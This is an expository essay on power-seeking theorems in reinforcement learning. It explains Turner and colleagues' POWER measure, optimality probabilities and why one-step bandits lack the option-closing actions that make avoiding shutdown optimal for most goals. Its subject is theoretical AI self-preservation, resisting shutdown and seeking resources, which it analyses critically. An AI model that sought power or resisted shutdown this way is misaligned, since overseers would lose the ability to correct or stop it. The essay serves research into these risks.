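# Why power-seeking theorems need actions that close off options: from one-step bandits to irreversible environments

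## Markov decision processes, bandits and the measure called POWER

Power-seeking theorems are results in the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. Roughly, they show that in certain environments most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. A program that answers one question and stops, for example, has no later options to protect, so we shouldn't expect a theorem about survival to apply to it. What must an environment contain before most goals favour keeping options open?

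The claim began as an informal argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, where Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", or tendencies that persist unless explicitly counteracted. These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the same argument, gives the example of a robot that cares only about chess. The robot has a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It also has a reason to gather space, time, free energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many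 intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He did not much like the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without feeling any urge to do so.

These arguments already assume things about the environment. The chess robot has a reason to resist being switched off only if it would stay off. Bostrom's case for self-preservation assumes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future and that the agent, if it still exists, will later be able to do something useful. Neither author worked out how much depends on these conditions.

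*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) responds to sceptics who say that worrying about power-seeking machines reads human motives into them. It makes no assumptions about motives. Instead, it holds the environment fixed, varies the goal, and compares how many goals make each action the best one. The version published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, traces the tendency to seek power to symmetries of the environment, which exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed.

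### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each possible next state for each state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number on each step it spends there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Turner and colleagues begin with a "rewardless" MDP, which has no reward function, so that they can combine the same environment with any reward function.

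Suppose a machine has two states, on and off. From on, it can stay on or switch off. From off, every action leads back to off. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for each state, and the only policies that differ meaningfully here are staying on and switching off. Both states are 1-cycles, which are states where at least one action lets the agent remain. Off is also a terminal state, one that no action leaves, which is the usual way to model shutdown or death. Switching off is an option-closing transition because the agent can reach the on state before it but not after.

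Some states are not 1-cycles. Suppose a robot can stay at its desk or step into a store room, and its next step from the store room always takes it back to the desk. The desk is a 1-cycle because the robot can stay there, but the store room is not. No move closes off an option, because the robot can always make the trip again.

The discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. An agent is farsighted if γ is near 1 and myopic if γ = 0, meaning it considers only the reward from its next move. At γ = 1, the sum of future rewards is usually infinite, so theorists instead compare policies by their long-run average reward and call a policy that maximises it average-optimal.

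A contextual bandit is a much simpler problem. The agent sees a context, acts once and collects a reward, and its action has no effect on which context comes next. Suppose a screen in a shop can show one of two adverts, and each visitor is either a student or a pensioner. The screen needs a policy because students and pensioners may respond to different adverts, but the advert it shows does not change the probability that the next visitor is a student. A contextual bandit is therefore an MDP in which the action does not affect the next context. Its rewards belong to pairs of a visitor and an advert, whereas Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, but each pair can be treated as its own outcome state.

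### Listing what an agent can do

Comparing states by the options they offer requires a list of those options, and each entry in the list is a visit distribution. A visit distribution gives, for one policy and one starting state, the discounted count of how often the agent visits each state. Suppose the machine starts in the on state and γ = 0.9. If it stays on, its visit distribution puts a weight of 10 on the on state, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it switches off at once, the weights are 1 on the on state and 9 on the off state. From the off state there is only one visit distribution, with a weight of 10 on the off state. The weights sum to 1/(1 − γ) whatever the policy.

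The value of a policy is then the sum of each state's weight times its reward. With rewards *a* for on and *b* for off, staying on is worth 10*a* and switching off is worth *a* + 9*b*. The goal enters the calculation only at this step, through the rewards, so everything about the environment that can matter to an optimal agent is in the set of visit distributions available from its state.

Turner and colleagues call an entry on the list dominated if it is never strictly better than all the others, whatever the rewards, and their theorems can ignore it. If the desk robot could also stay in the store room, going back and forth would be dominated, because it would never be strictly better than staying in whichever room has the higher reward. In the original version, the robot cannot stay in the store room, so going back and forth is the only way to collect that room's reward more than once,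 and the entry is not dominated.

For farsighted agents, a coarser list, of recurrent state distributions, is enough. A recurrent state distribution gives the long-run share of time that a policy spends in each state. Formally, it is the limit of the visit distribution multiplied by 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. The desk robot has two, one with all its time at the desk and one with half at the desk and half in the store room. The machine that starts in the on state also has two, always on and always off. A path through ten rooms that ends in the off state has the same recurrent state distribution as one that goes there directly, so rewards collected only in passing don't affect which policies are average-optimal.

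### POWER

Turner and colleagues adopt some philosophers' view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single reward function R, the optimal value V∗(s, γ) is the greatest discounted reward that any policy can collect from state s, so it measures how well the agent can achieve that one goal. Averaging V∗ over many reward functions gives a first measure of power.

This average has two faults. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already stands, over which the agent has no control. A state that always pays handsomely and then drops the agent into a dead end would score well, although the agent there has nothing to decide. The average also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). Both repairs are in the definition:

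POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being at s. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front is the reciprocal of that sum. So POWER is an average reward per step, counted from the next step on, for an agent that acts optimally for whichever reward function is drawn. The capitals distinguish this quantity from power in the everyday sense.

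The numbers depend on the distribution of rewards, and the worked examples all draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent with *n* equally accessible outcomes can then get the largest of *n* draws. The chance that all *n* draws fall below *x* is *x*^*n*, and integrating 1 − *x*^*n* from 0 to 1 gives a mean of n/(n + 1) for the largest. This mean is 1/2 for one outcome, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. Each extra option helps, but by less than the one before, with the second adding 1/6 and the third 1/12.

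In the machine example, every future step from off gives reward *b*, so POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. From on, the best policy collects the larger of *a* and *b* on every future step, and POWER is 2/3. Both figures hold at every discount rate above 0 and below 1. Without POWER's corrections, the average optimal value of the off state is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, although the agent's situation is the same.

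For the desk robot, POWER does vary with γ. At the desk it equals (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for a myopic robot and close to 7/12 for a farsighted one. The robot can go to two places, but if the store room is the better one, it can be there only every other step. Counting reachable states would not capture this limit. Turner and colleagues criticize an older measure, information-theoretic empowerment, on similar grounds. In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in *n* steps. Someone has to choose *n*, and in one of their small examples the result depends on whether *n* is even.

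POWER cannot exceed the expected reward of the best state in the environment, and it reaches this maximum if the agent can move to any state in one step and stay there. With *n* states and uniform rewards, the maximum is n/(n + 1).

By definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. This average is 2/3 for staying on and 1/2 for switching off, so staying on seeks more POWER. The ranking depends on the distribution over goals. If the distribution puts all its probability on a single goal that rewards only the off state, then the off state has as much POWER as any state can have.

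### How often an action is best

In the two-state machine, an action can lead to more POWER without being optimal more often. An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal when the reward function is drawn from the given distribution. At the on state, the draw is equally likely to favor *a* or *b*, so staying on and switching off are each optimal with probability 1/2. The on state still has higher POWER than the off state because an agent there can choose whether to stay on.

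The two measures can also rank actions in opposite orders. Turner and colleagues give an example with γ = 1 in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal with probability only 1/3, against 2/3 for northeast. The following layout gives these numbers. North leads to a garden, where the agent can stay or walk on into a hall. Northeast leads directly to the hall, which opens onto two rooms that the agent can enter but never leave. From the garden the agent can end up in any of three places, and the best of three reward draws averages 3/4. From the hall it can end up only in the two rooms, so the average is 2/3. But the garden is the best of the three places only one time in three. Otherwise the agent will end up in a room anyway, and stopping in the garden first means one less step at the room's higher reward.

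POWER depends on how well the agent does on average, while optimality probability depends on how often an action is optimal. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median. The distinction matters for the argument about AI because "this action leads to more control" and "most goals recommend this action" need separate proofs, though the informal literature tends to treat them as one claim.

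### What "most reward functions" means

The theorems count rearrangements of a reward function, which avoids the question of where a probability distribution came from. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

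| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

The ghost is best in two arrangements and a fruit is best in the other four. This does not depend on the particular numbers 10, 5 and 0. If a reward function makes the ghost strictly best, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's gives one arrangement that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's gives another.

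The general definition is that a claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements strictly favour the claim as strictly favour its opposite. Ties are not counted. For example, utilities of 1, 1 and 0 have three distinct arrangements. The ghost ties for first in two of them and loses to both fruits in the third, so one arrangement favours the fruits and none favours the ghost.

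"Most" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because it includes an even split. In the two-state machine, half the arrangements favour staying on and half favour switching off, so by this definition most reward functions favour staying on and most also favour switching off. A real tendency also requires the reverse statement to be false. Turner and colleagues therefore add a condition to their main results that ensures this.

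If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the uniform examples, then shuffling the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. A result that holds for most rearrangements of a distribution must therefore hold for this one. This means a uniform example can refute a claim about most reward functions, which is how Turner and colleagues use the north and northeast example, but it can't prove one on its own.

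The method's main weakness is that it gives every rearrangement of rewards the same weight. People who design an AI system try to write down a good reward function, and some arrangements are far more likely to occur to them than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that does not favour bad forms of power-seeking. That reply seems fair, but it is a conjecture about designers that the counting argument does not support.

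### The agents the theorems describe

The 2021 theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues note that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they explicitly do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the optimality assumption, with trained agents in mind.

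Because POWER assumes an optimal policy, it can also exceed what a realistic agent could achieve. Any reader has some policy that would buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has an astronomical number of actions. From the start, half the actions lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third terminal state, one leads to a fourth, and the rest lead to a fifth. An optimal agent can choose among all five, so with uniform rewards its POWER at the start is 5/6. An agent that has explored for any reasonable length of time has almost certainly found only three of them, so its figure is 3/4. An agent that knows nothing and acts at random gets 1/2. The optimal agent has more POWER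 after going right, where it can reach three terminal states, than after going left, where it can reach two. The agent with ordinary experience has more options on the left, because it knows how to reach both terminal states there but only one on the right.

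## A one-step contextual bandit

In a contextual bandit, an action can protect or destroy very little, and no action leads to more POWER than another. The bandit calculations below apply the definitions of Turner and colleagues, who give the POWER of a terminal state but do not work through a bandit.

Suppose a quiz machine is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and can answer Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. An MDP of this task must specify what happens after the answer, and the literature has two conventions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in reinforcement learning, defines a contextual bandit as an MDP with a horizon of 1, meaning that the agent makes one decision and the process stops. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, allows the process to continue, but each new context is independent of the agent's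 earlier actions. Under both conventions, all four answers leave the machine with the same future options.

### When the task stops after the answer

The stopping version has five states, one for the question and one for each answer. Each answer leads with certainty to its own state, and all four answer states are terminal. Once the machine is in the Canberra state it stays there, so the value of that state is R/(1 − γ), where R is its reward. The definition of POWER then gives

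POWER(Canberra, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[R/(1 − γ) − R] = (1 − γ)/γ × γ/(1 − γ) × E[R] = E[R]

The discount rate cancels, leaving the expected reward of the state. With uniform rewards this is 1/2, the value Turner and colleagues give for a terminal state. It is the same for Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, so no answer seeks strictly more POWER than another.

Before the machine answers, POWER is 4/5, the mean of the best of four draws. Every answer lowers it to 1/2 and is an option-closing transition, because a machine that has answered Canberra can no longer reach the Sydney state. All actions in a bandit of this form are therefore irreversible, but the agent still has no reason to prefer one for the options it leaves open. Such a preference requires some actions to close off more options than others.

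Each answer is also equally likely to be optimal. Answering Canberra is worth the question's reward plus γ/(1 − γ) times the reward of the Canberra state. The values of the other answers have the same form, so the best answer is the one whose state has the highest reward. If the rewards are independent and uniform, each of the four answers is best with probability 1/4, or 1/*k* if there are *k* answers.

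This result is unsurprising because uniform rewards treat the answers alike. Suppose instead that the designer will very probably reward the correct answer, so that the expected reward is 0.9 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney. The Canberra state then has POWER of 0.9 and the Sydney state 0.2, so answering Canberra seeks more POWER under this distribution. But if we swap the rewards of those two states in every reward function, we get another distribution in which the figures are 0.2 and 0.9. The swap pairs the distributions that favour Canberra one-to-one with those that favour Sydney, so exactly as many rearrangements of any distribution favour Canberra as favour Sydney. Neither answer therefore has more POWER for most reward functions, unless "most" includes a tie.

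Each answer is also optimal equally often. If the answer states get rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order, there are 24 possible orders. Each answer is best in six of them, and Canberra has a higher reward than Sydney in exactly half. Permuting the question state's reward as well gives more orders, but the split between answers is still equal.

The gap between 0.9 and 0.2 in the lopsided case comes from the modelling convention that a terminal state gives its reward forever. The machine keeps being rewarded for answering Canberra, whereas a real quiz would reward the answer once. We can correct this by making all four answer states lead to a single shared end state. The value of an answer state, apart from its own reward, is then γ/(1 − γ) times the reward of the end state. Its POWER is the expected reward of the end state, which is the same for all four answers under every distribution,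 including the lopsided one. We no longer need to swap rewards, because the answers now differ only in their own rewards, which POWER leaves out.

### When another question follows

In the continuing version, the machine answers and then gets a new question, which comes from the same distribution whatever the machine answered. *Reinforcement Learning* gives this condition as

p(w_t | w_{t−1}, a_t) = p(w_t)

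where w_t is the state of the world at time *t* and a_t is the agent's action. The probability of each next state is the same for every previous state and every action. One of the overview's examples is the choice between a drug and a placebo for the current patient in a clinical trial.

Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent at a state if they have the same transition probabilities there, that is, if T(s, a₁) = T(s, a₂). If a room has two doors onto the same spot in a corridor, leaving by one is equivalent to leaving by the other. The definition compares only next-state probabilities, so it doesn't matter what the actions are called or how the agent carries them out. When the states of a continuing bandit are just the questions, all answers are equivalent at every question.

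If the states are only questions, however, a reward attached to a state cannot depend on the answer. All policies then have the same visit distribution, so every answer is optimal for every reward function and has an optimality probability of 1. POWER is equal after every answer, but only because Canberra and Perth receive the same reward, so the setup no longer models a quiz. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this problem by attaching rewards to state-action pairs when they analyse a single choice among actions. Using outcome states, such as "asked about Australia, answered Canberra", also avoids it and keeps the 2021 definitions intact.

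With outcome states, each round takes two steps. The machine goes from a question to an outcome, and then from the outcome to the next question. The four answers now lead to four different states, so strictly by the definition they are no longer equivalent. But the equivalence reappears one step later, because every outcome state leads to new questions with the same probabilities, whatever the machine does there.

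If *c* is the question and *a* the answer, the value of their outcome state is

V∗(c, a) = R(c, a) + γ × Σ p(c′) V∗(c′)

where the sum runs over all possible next questions c′. Subtracting R(c, a), averaging over reward functions and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives

POWER(c, a) = (1 − γ) × E[Σ p(c′) V∗(c′)]

Neither *c* nor *a* appears on the right-hand side, so POWER is equal after every answer, for every bounded distribution of rewards and every discount rate (at 0 and 1, POWER is the limit of its values nearby). The equality holds even if we know exactly which reward function the agent has, because it doesn't rely on counting rearrangements. Turner and colleagues prove a general identity that gives the same result: POWER at a state is 1 − γ times the best expected value available from the next state, averaged over reward functions. Two states that offer the same next states with the same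 probabilities therefore have the same POWER.

The numbers are easy to work out if the machine only ever gets the question about Australia, which makes it a multi-armed bandit, the special case in which the context never changes. From any outcome, the machine returns to the question, answers again, returns again, and so on. With uniform rewards, the question's own reward averages 1/2 and the best of the four outcomes averages 4/5, and

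POWER = (1/2 + 4γ/5)/(1 + γ)

This is about 0.64 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1. It is the same after all four answers. It differs from the 1/2 in the stopping version because here the machine can answer again.

Now suppose we are certain of the reward function, which gives 1 to the Canberra outcome and 0 to everything else. In the stopping version, the Canberra state has POWER of 1 and the Perth state has POWER of 0. In the continuing version, both states have POWER of about 0.47 at γ = 0.9, because a machine that answers Perth loses one reward but can still answer Canberra next time.

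### Better answers, longer horizons and a million rounds

Equal POWER does not make the agent indifferent between answers. At the question in the continuing version, answering Canberra rather than Sydney changes the machine's total by

γ × (R(Canberra) − R(Sydney))

because the outcome is one step away and everything after it cancels. With rewards of 1 and 0 and γ = 0.9, answering Sydney costs the machine 0.9. That is a perfectly good reason to answer Canberra, but it depends on the particular reward function and reverses if the two rewards change places. The argument for instrumental convergence needs a reason that survives most such changes. A bandit has no reasons of that kind.

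Making the agent farsighted doesn't create an incentive to seek power. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 raises the total weight on present and future rewards from 10 to 1,000, but the future rewards are the same after every answer, so they don't change the order of the four options. In the stopping version, γ/(1 − γ) rises from 9 to 999, but it multiplies the reward of every answer alike. A myopic agent picks the same answer, so a true bandit has no power-seeking for a low γ to prevent.

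Repeating the bandit doesn't give the agent a reason to seek power either. Over a million rounds, if answering Canberra earns a reward of 1 and answering Sydney earns 0.2, an agent that always answers Sydney about Australia can lose as much as 800,000 in undiscounted reward. But each round's reward depends only on the question and answer in that round, so the agent maximises the total by maximising each reward separately. No answer adds or removes a round or changes which questions come up, so even a large future reward gives the agent no reason to try to prolong the game.

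Rounds are still linked in one way if the agent has to learn the rewards as it goes. Trying Perth today shows the agent what reward Perth will give tomorrow, and an answer it has never tried is more informative than a familiar one. Turner and Tadepalli consider a learner that sometimes tries actions at random and afterwards picks the one with the highest estimated reward. With enough trials, it has almost certainly tried every action and behaves like an agent that knew the rewards from the start. POWER leaves out the learning stage because its definition assumes optimal behaviour for whichever reward function comes up. An agent may therefore have a reason to explore in a bandit even though all answers lead to equal POWER. Exploring gives it information about the rewards but no control over which questions come next.

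### What Proposition 6.9 gives

Proposition 6.9 in the paper by Turner and colleagues is the result that seems most likely to find a power-seeking tendency here, since it covers every discount rate and concerns two actions available at one state. It starts from the list of visit distributions open to the agent after each action. If we can swap the labels of some states in pairs and so turn the whole list for Sydney into part of the list for Canberra, then Canberra's list contains a copy of Sydney's. Two conclusions can follow:

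- Canberra leads to at least as much POWER as Sydney for most reward functions, provided that the agent can't return to the question after answering Sydney.
- Canberra is optimal at least as often as Sydney for most reward functions, provided that the agent can reach the states that lie beyond these two answers only by giving one of them, or an equivalent answer.

In the stopping version, both conditions hold. Each list has a single entry. Canberra's entry has weight 1 on the question and γ/(1 − γ) on the Canberra state, and Sydney's has the same weights on the question and the Sydney state. Swapping the labels of the two answer states turns each list into the other, so both conclusions hold for Canberra over Sydney and for Sydney over Canberra. A further clause of the proposition rules out such ties when the larger list has an entry left over after the copying and that entry is strictly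 best for some reward function. Here no entry is left over, so the result is a tie.

In the continuing version, the machine returns to the question about Australia, so the condition for the POWER conclusion fails. Numbering the rounds fixes this, because the question in round 17 never comes up again, and the inequality then holds in both directions, as before. With three or more answers, the condition for optimality fails even if we number the rounds, because the machine can also reach the next round by answering Perth, which is equivalent to neither Canberra nor Sydney. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and we can show directly that there is no tendency toward either answer. The Canberra and Sydney outcomes have the same onward transitions, so swapping their rewards turns any reward function that makes Canberra strictly better into one that makes Sydney strictly better.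 The earlier calculation showed that their POWER is also exactly equal.

The set "any answer but Canberra" is optimal more often than Canberra only because it contains three answers. Turner and Tadepalli, who study this effect, think it is less concerning when it applies to actions than to final outcomes.

### The assumption that carries the argument

All of this assumes a model in which the action does not affect later states. The causal diagrams in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* have an arrow from the action to the next state for an MDP but not for a contextual bandit. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) instead defines an MDP as a sequence of contextual bandits whose context depends on previous states and actions.

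A real system may not satisfy the bandit assumption that actions don't affect later contexts, even if engineers call it a bandit and trained it as one. The assumption holds if an examiner fixes a list of questions in advance and the system works through it, because the answers can't affect which questions come up. If the system answers members of the public, the assumption needs checking, because people who get a bad answer may not come back, and the next context then depends on the last action.

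The choice of what counts as one action matters just as much. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* points out that many simple causal models reduce to a contextual bandit if we define the context, the action and the outcome suitably. For example, we could treat a plan for a whole week as a single action and the result on Sunday as its reward. In the stopping version, with uniform rewards for the results, all such plans would lead to equal POWER. But the week contains many decisions, and a plan that has the machine switch itself off on Monday leaves it with nothing to decide on Tuesday. The bandit model has no state for Tuesday, so it cannot represent this difference.

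## Two choices in a row: the smallest case with an incentive

A model must include a decision on Tuesday to distinguish a plan that switches the machine off on Monday from one that doesn't. The two-state machine includes that decision, since a machine that stays on on Monday can still switch off on Tuesday. But staying on is optimal for only half of reward functions, even though the on state has more POWER than the off state (2/3 against 1/2).

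The extra POWER makes no difference because the machine faces the same choice tomorrow as today. A machine that stays on can still switch off tomorrow, but it could have switched off today. The rewards don't change, so if off has the higher reward, the machine loses a day of it by waiting, and if on has the higher reward, the machine never switches off. The options an action leaves open can make it better for some goal only if they include an outcome that the agent can't reach as soon by acting differently.

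### Close or open

Suppose an agent stands at a door. If it closes the door, it stays outside for good, in a terminal state z. If it opens the door, it enters a hall m, and on the next step it must go into one of two rooms, x or y, both terminal. The rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the earlier examples, and each letter stands for both a state and its reward.

Closing earns the agent z on every step from the next one on, which is worth γz/(1 − γ). Opening earns it m once and then the better of the two rooms forever, which is worth γm + γ² max(x, y)/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by (1 − γ)/γ shows that opening is better when

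(1 − γ)m + γ max(x, y) > z

The left side is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it also lies between 0 and 1. A uniform reward z falls below any such number *t* with probability *t*. The probability that opening is optimal is therefore the mean of the left side. The hall's reward averages 1/2 and the better of two rooms averages 2/3, so

P(open) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

If the hall leads to *n* rooms instead of two, the best of them averages n/(n + 1), and the same steps give

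P(open) = 1/2 + γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1))

| γ | Two rooms | Three rooms | Ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.583 | 0.625 | 0.705 |
| 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.725 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.909 |

The discount rate limits how much extra rooms can raise the probability that the agent keeps the door open. That probability stays below (1 + γ)/2 however many rooms there are, so an agent with γ = 0.5 closes the door for more than a quarter of reward functions even if the hall leads to a million rooms.

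The figure of 1/2 + γ/6 is the net result of changes in both directions. A fully myopic agent compares the hall with z, while an average-optimal agent compares the better room with z. For a quarter of reward functions, the hall is worse than z but the better room is better than z. The agent then switches from closing to opening as γ rises. With m = 0.2, z = 0.6 and a better room worth 0.9, for example, the switch comes at γ = 4/7. For a twelfth of reward functions, the hall is better than z but both rooms are worse, so the agent switches from opening to closing as γ rises. The difference between 1/4 and 1/12 is the 1/6 in the formula.

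In the 2019 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues proved that such switching and instrumental convergence occur together in deterministic environments where every state's reward comes from the same continuous distribution. In these environments, some action is more likely to be optimal than an alternative at some discount rate exactly when the probability that some visit distribution is optimal changes with the discount rate. They also showed that a switch is possible exactly when some reward function makes the agent choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The two-state machine and the stopping version of the quiz don't allow a switch because all their outcomes are one step away.

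### Taking the ingredients away

The incentive to open disappears if any one of three things is missing. The first is a choice at the second step. With a single room behind the hall, the agent still makes two moves, but the second is forced. The left side of the inequality becomes (1 − γ)m + γx, which has a mean of 1/2 at every discount rate, so opening is optimal half the time.

With γ = 0, the agent compares the reward of the hall with that of z, and each is higher half the time. Turner and colleagues proved that, in general, there is no instrumental convergence at γ = 0 when rewards are identically distributed. But the hall's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate, even in the limit as γ falls to 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis on the same theory, explains that at γ = 0, if each action leads with certainty to one next state, the actions that seek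 the most POWER are those leading to states with the most exits. The hall's POWER is calculated from rewards starting in the rooms, one step after the hall. A fully myopic agent at the door ignores those rewards, so it can have a POWER-seeking action available and no reason to take it.

The remaining way to remove the incentive is to end the episode after the first action. The agent then collects the reward of the hall or of z once, so the task is a one-step bandit again. Longer episodes restore the incentive gradually. If the agent collects *T* undiscounted rewards after its first action, opening gives it one reward from the hall and *T* − 1 from the better room, and the probability that opening is optimal is 2/3 − 1/(6*T*). This is 1/2 for *T* = 1, 7/12 for *T* = 2 and 0.65 for *T* = 10. These match the figures for γ = 0, 0.5 and 0.9, because a discount rate of 1 − 1/*T* and a horizon of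 *T* steps put the same share of weight on the rooms.

In many tasks, only the final outcome counts. If the hall has no reward of its own and the agent doesn't discount, it picks the best of z, x and y. Each is best for a third of reward functions, so the probability of opening is 2/3, without taking the limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and Tadepalli's count for Pac-Man has this form, with the ghost in the place of z. Discounting matters more in this version, because the agent gets nothing while it waits. With discounting, opening is better when γ max(x, y) > z, which has probability 2γ/3. Below γ = 3/4, most agents close the door, because the loss from arriving one step later outweighs the benefit of choosing between two rooms.

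Distance has a similar effect. Suppose the agent has to pass through *k* halls in a row, each with its own uniform reward, before it can choose a room. The probability of opening becomes 1/2 + γ^k/6. With ten halls this is about 0.56 at γ = 0.9 and 0.65 at γ = 0.99. Turner and colleagues proved the corresponding result for POWER, which moves closer to the mean reward of a single state with each forced step. An agent that looks ten steps ahead has little reason to protect a choice fifty steps away, even a large one.

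### What the uniform rewards contribute

All these figures assume uniform rewards. The stronger claim, that opening is optimal for most reward functions in the sense of counting rearrangements, would need a theorem such as Proposition 6.9. That proposition does not apply to the door at any discount rate between 0 and 1, because the visit distributions after opening do not contain a copy of those after closing. At γ = 0.9, for example, closing puts a weight of 1 on the start and 9 on z, while opening puts 1 on the start, 0.9 on the hall and 8.1 on a room. Relabelling the states cannot turn a single weight of 9 into weights of 0.9 and 8.1.

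No proof could close this gap, because the claim is false. Suppose the five states have the rewards 1,000, 999, 990, 900 and 0 in some order, and let γ = 0.5. Of the 120 possible orders, opening is strictly better in 50 and closing in 70. Four of the rewards are close together, so the main risk is landing on the 0. An agent that opens the door can avoid a bad room, but it has to pass through the hall even if the hall's reward is 0. An agent that closes the door visits only z. With the same five rewards and γ above 0.999, the single step in the hall hardly counts, and opening is better in 80 of the 120 orders.

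This doesn't show up with the uniform distribution because it is symmetric about its mean. For any continuous symmetric distribution, (1 − γ)m + γx is above z exactly half the time, and being able to take y instead can only help, so opening is optimal more than half the time at every positive γ. The argument fails for skewed distributions, and the theory gives no reason to expect real goals to have symmetric rewards.

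Proposition 6.9 applies to the door if the agent can stay in the hall for as long as it likes. The list after opening then has an entry with weight 1 on the start and γ/(1 − γ) on the hall. Swapping the labels of the hall and z turns the entry for closing into this one. The agent can't return to the door after closing it, and it can reach these states only by opening or closing, so both conditions of the proposition hold, and both of its conclusions favour opening. The swap leaves the entries that end in x and y unmatched, which rules out a general tie at discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

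With uniform rewards, the probability that opening is better rises to 1/2 + γ/4, the same as for a hall with three rooms. For the five skewed rewards at γ = 0.5, opening is now better in 60 of the 120 orders and closing in the other 60, which is the split least favourable to opening that the proposition permits.

Assuming that the agent can stay in the hall is mild for a physical place, but many intermediate steps, such as a half-finished negotiation, don't allow it. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries that the proposition requires hard to satisfy. Their theorem for γ = 1 covers the door without this assumption, because rewards collected along the way no longer matter.

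### Carrying a policy to another discount rate

The formula 1/2 + γ/6 seems to offer a simple safeguard. An agent with γ = 0.1 opens the door for about 52% of reward functions, which is barely a tendency, so a designer who worries about agents that keep their options open could train them to be short-sighted. Proposition E.30, in the appendix to the paper by Turner and colleagues, shows the weakness of this idea. Take any reward function R and discount rate γ, and choose any other rate γ* strictly between 0 and 1. There is always a second reward function R′ that has exactly the same optimal policies at γ* as R has at γ. The construction is explicit:

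R′(s) = V∗_R(s, γ) − γ* × max_a E[V∗_R(s′, γ)]

where s′ is the state that follows s after action a. It works because optimal values obey the Bellman equation, by which the value of a state is its reward plus the discount rate times the best expected value of the next state. The formula chooses the rewards so that the old values satisfy this equation at the new rate. The equation has only one solution, so the old values are also the optimal values for R′ at γ*. In both problems the best actions are those that lead to the highest expected value on the next step. The values are the same, so the best actions are too.

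The door gives a concrete case. Here the original discount rate is 0.9 and the new one is 0.1.

| State | Reward R | Optimal value at γ = 0.9 | Reward R′ for γ* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7.47 | 6.64 |
| Hall m | 0.2 | 8.30 | 7.40 |
| Outside z | 0.6 | 6.00 | 5.40 |
| Room x | 0.9 | 9.00 | 8.10 |
| Room y | 0.3 | 3.00 | 2.70 |

Under R, an agent with γ = 0.9 opens the door and goes to x, while an agent with γ = 0.1 closes it, because the hall's reward is low and x is too far off. Under R′, the agent with γ = 0.1 opens the door. The hall had the lowest reward under R of any state except the start, but under R′ its reward is higher than z's because it includes most of the value of x. As γ* falls towards 0, R′ approaches the optimal value, so a nearly myopic agent is rewarded at each step for the long-run value of its current state.

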